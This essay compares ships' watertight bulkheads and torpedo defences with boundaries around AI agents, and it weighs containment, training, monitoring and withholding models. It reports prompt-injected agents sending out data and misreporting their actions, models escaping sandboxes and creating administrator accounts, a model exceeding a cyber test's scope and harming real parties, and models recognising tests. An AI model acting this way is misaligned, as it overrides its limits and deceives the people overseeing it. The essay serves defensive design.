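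Agent failures also leave much less time to respond. The *Titanic* took more than two and a half hours to sink, while the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. A damage-control officer can decide which bulkheads to defend after seeing the flooding, but an agent's owner usually has to set limits on the damage in advance. The comparison therefore supports barriers more strongly than repair parties, though responders still matter in slow failures like the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, which ran for days.

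Flooding also has effects that the crew will notice, even if they misread the cause: the ship leans, sits lower in the water or loses power. A hijacked agent may leave nothing unusual to see. Anthropic notes that if text returned by a tool has persuaded an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. The agent's own report isn't reliable either, because a hijacked model may leave out what it did or invent a plausible reason for it.

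Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what tools return before the model reads it, even though this slows the agent down and misses some attacks. A company can also compare the agent's actions with records the agent does not control. The online shop, for instance, could match refunds against the goods returned to its warehouse. That would expose a false refund within days, but would not reveal that someone had copied the customer list.

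### Boundaries that weaken as models improve

A sound steel bulkhead that held back the sea last year will probably hold this year, but a software boundary can get weaker without anyone changing it, because a new model may find a flaw that older models missed. Anthropic says it has seen its Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task.

Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic's November model is better at finding software flaws and less likely to break out of sandboxes in controlled tests. Both changes are useful to customers, but together they make the sandbox depend more on the model's good behaviour, which is a drawback in a barrier meant to work when the model misbehaves.

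People also weakened ships' walls by fitting doors, running hoses through hatches and leaving drainage holes open. But unlike water, agents can sometimes change the boundaries meant to contain them, as they did in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident by creating administrator accounts. A shipowner has to recalculate the index after a major refit, while a company running agents should retest its boundaries whenever it installs a new model, connects a tool or issues a broader credential.

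### A crew that can also be the hazard

Bulkheads do little to protect a ship from the people who operate their doors. On 21 June 1919, German sailors sank 52 of the 74 German ships that the British were holding at Scapa Flow, in Scotland, after the First World War. They opened valves to the sea and left watertight doors open. On some ships, they had bored holes through the bulkheads beforehand.

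This was exceptional for ships, but an agent deployment always faces the risk, because the agent doing the work can also cause the damage. In one test, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs (21%) the model went beyond the scope of the test without any instruction from an outside attacker, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the test ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general-release models, so the rate is a poor guide to how often an office assistant would misbehave. The test does show that a capable model can cause outside harm while pursuing its assigned task.

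Agents increasingly help respond to failures too. They sort alerts, review one another's actions and reconstruct what happened, as they did for Hugging Face. But a responder that runs the same model as the agent at fault may make the same mistake. Matsuoka adds that agents with access to recovery systems could damage backups, restore contaminated memory or reinfect machines that staff had just rebuilt.

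A merchant ship's crew is naturally separate from the sea, but a company has to deliberately separate the responding agent from the failure it is handling. The responding agent should have its own credentials and no permission to alter the evidence. It should not take instructions from the logs it reads, which may contain the attacker's text. A person or fixed software should control the final step of restoring access. These measures limit the damage a bad judgement by the responder can do, but they don't make its judgement independent.

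### Torpedoes and underwater protection

A defender of the comparison could point to warships instead of merchant ships, because enemies studied warships' hulls and designed weapons to beat them. By the 1880s, torpedoes could seriously damage a battleship below the waterline, where its main armour did not reach. In 1884 the British naval architect Edward Reed proposed an armoured inner hull, but the navy did not adopt it because it took up too much space and required thinner armour elsewhere.

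Early designers relied on the ship's coal to absorb an explosion, with a lengthwise bulkhead behind it to stop what got through. This protection shrank as the ship burned the coal. Coal dust could also explode, and the bunkers could not be watertight because the crew needed openings to reach the coal. Switching to oil solved much of this from the 1910s, because the crew could refill an empty fuel tank with water.

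In 1914 the British navy fitted four old cruisers with bulges devised by its chief designer, Eustace Tennyson-d'Eyncourt. A bulge was an extra compartment outside the hull, filled partly with air and partly with water, that made a torpedo explode away from the ship's vital spaces. When a torpedo hit one of the cruisers, HMS *Grafton*, in 1917, the damage stayed in the bulge apart from a few splinter holes. HMS *Terror*, a shore-bombardment ship built with bulges, survived three torpedoes.

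The sinking of HMS *Glatton* also showed how strong this protection could be. She caught fire in Dover Harbour in September 1918, close to an ammunition ship, and the admiral there ordered her sunk before she could explode. The first torpedoes failed to sink her because of her bulges. Half an hour later, a larger torpedo sank her by striking the hole the earlier ones had made.

Some designers later built several layers into the hull. The American *Tennessee* class, designed in 1915, had three armoured bulkheads and three liquid-filled compartments on each side, with an empty space outside them. Torpedo designers responded with magnetic triggers, which could set off the charge beneath the keel, where side protection was of little use. Bulges also made ships wider and slower, and ships that hung nets around themselves to catch torpedoes could use them only when stationary.

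This history shows that much of the comparison still holds. Compartments can work against an enemy who adapts, especially when they limit the effect of a hit and do not depend on predicting exactly where it will land. The history also supports designing for the worst plausible attack and checking each route separately. The *Glatton* shows that a barrier can survive one attack and still be too damaged to stop the next, much as a stolen credential can make a second intrusion easier.

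The contest between naval attackers and defenders was slow and expensive. A new torpedo took years to develop, and a submarine that attacked a warship risked being sunk. An automated attacker can rewrite a prompt injection within minutes, often with little risk of being caught. Navies could also explode charges against test structures and be fairly confident that steel would behave the same way in war, but a test of a language model covers only the inputs the testers tried.

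An attacker can use prompt injection to persuade an AI agent to let an attack through. The underwater protection of warships includes no defense against this, because a torpedo cannot persuade the crew to open a door. The comparison therefore works best for barriers that no argument can change, such as a missing credential or a bank's transfer limit. It is much weaker for an AI reviewer that decides which requests to allow.

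### Competing priorities

People who accept all of this can still disagree about whether to start by strengthening the boundaries around agents, making the models behave better and monitoring them more closely, or withholding a system that could do too much damage.

Anthropic recommends setting boundaries before steering the model's behaviour. It bases this mainly on the staged credential theft and the upload of files to an attacker's account. The adaptive tests support this order, since the defences that held were mostly outside the model.

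Boundaries cannot settle every case. A network rule cannot check whether a customer's kettle is really broken, and a rule strict enough to stop every doubtful refund would make the agent useless. Custom-built boundaries can also fail, and strict designs such as CaMeL make agents less capable.

Much harm comes from actions that are right in some situations and wrong in others, and only something that understands the situation can tell which. That is the main argument for improving models and watching them closely. Models have already improved a lot. In tests by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 100 attempts was 63% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5–6% for Opus 4.7, although the two tests may not have been identical. Someone who expects this improvement to continue could reasonably spend more on training than on containment.

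Good results in tests may not carry over to situations nobody tested, particularly since models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Different kinds of good behaviour also don't always improve together. The September system card that reported Anthropic's best resistance to injection also slightly raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour, from "very low" to "low".

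Withholding a system makes most sense when nobody can put a believable limit on the damage it could do. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from release in April 2026 because it considered the potential damage too great. It expects to release models with similar abilities more widely as defenders strengthen important systems. The case for waiting is that even a small chance of failure is unacceptable if the loss could be enormous and permanent. A boundary is also less reassuring when the model inside it is unusually good at finding flaws.

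Waiting also deprives customers of a useful tool, including those who would have used it to repair their own systems. By one estimate, models that anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the leading ones, so one company's restraint may give defenders only limited extra time. A model withheld from the public may also still run inside the laboratory, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an internal test.

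A developer can choose a middle course between releasing a model fully and withholding it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model sold in two forms. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This arrangement should reduce deliberate misuse by outsiders. It does less to stop a model from misbehaving on its own or an attacker from hijacking an approved customer's agent, because vetting the customer does not change either risk.

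Much of the disagreement is about whether a company can cap the damage in advance and test that the cap holds. It usually can for a refund agent, and a daily limit at the bank is cheaper and more certain than waiting for a better model. The model's behaviour matters more when an agent has to judge which of many permitted actions is right. If an agent could find unknown flaws in the systems around it, the company may have no cap it can trust.

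An ordinary company can't control whether a laboratory releases a model, but it can withhold individual powers from an agent. For example, it might let an agent draft payments for months without giving it the credential to send them. This is somewhat inconvenient every day, as a bulkhead without a door is, and the company can reconsider when it has a limit that still works against an attacker who knows about it.
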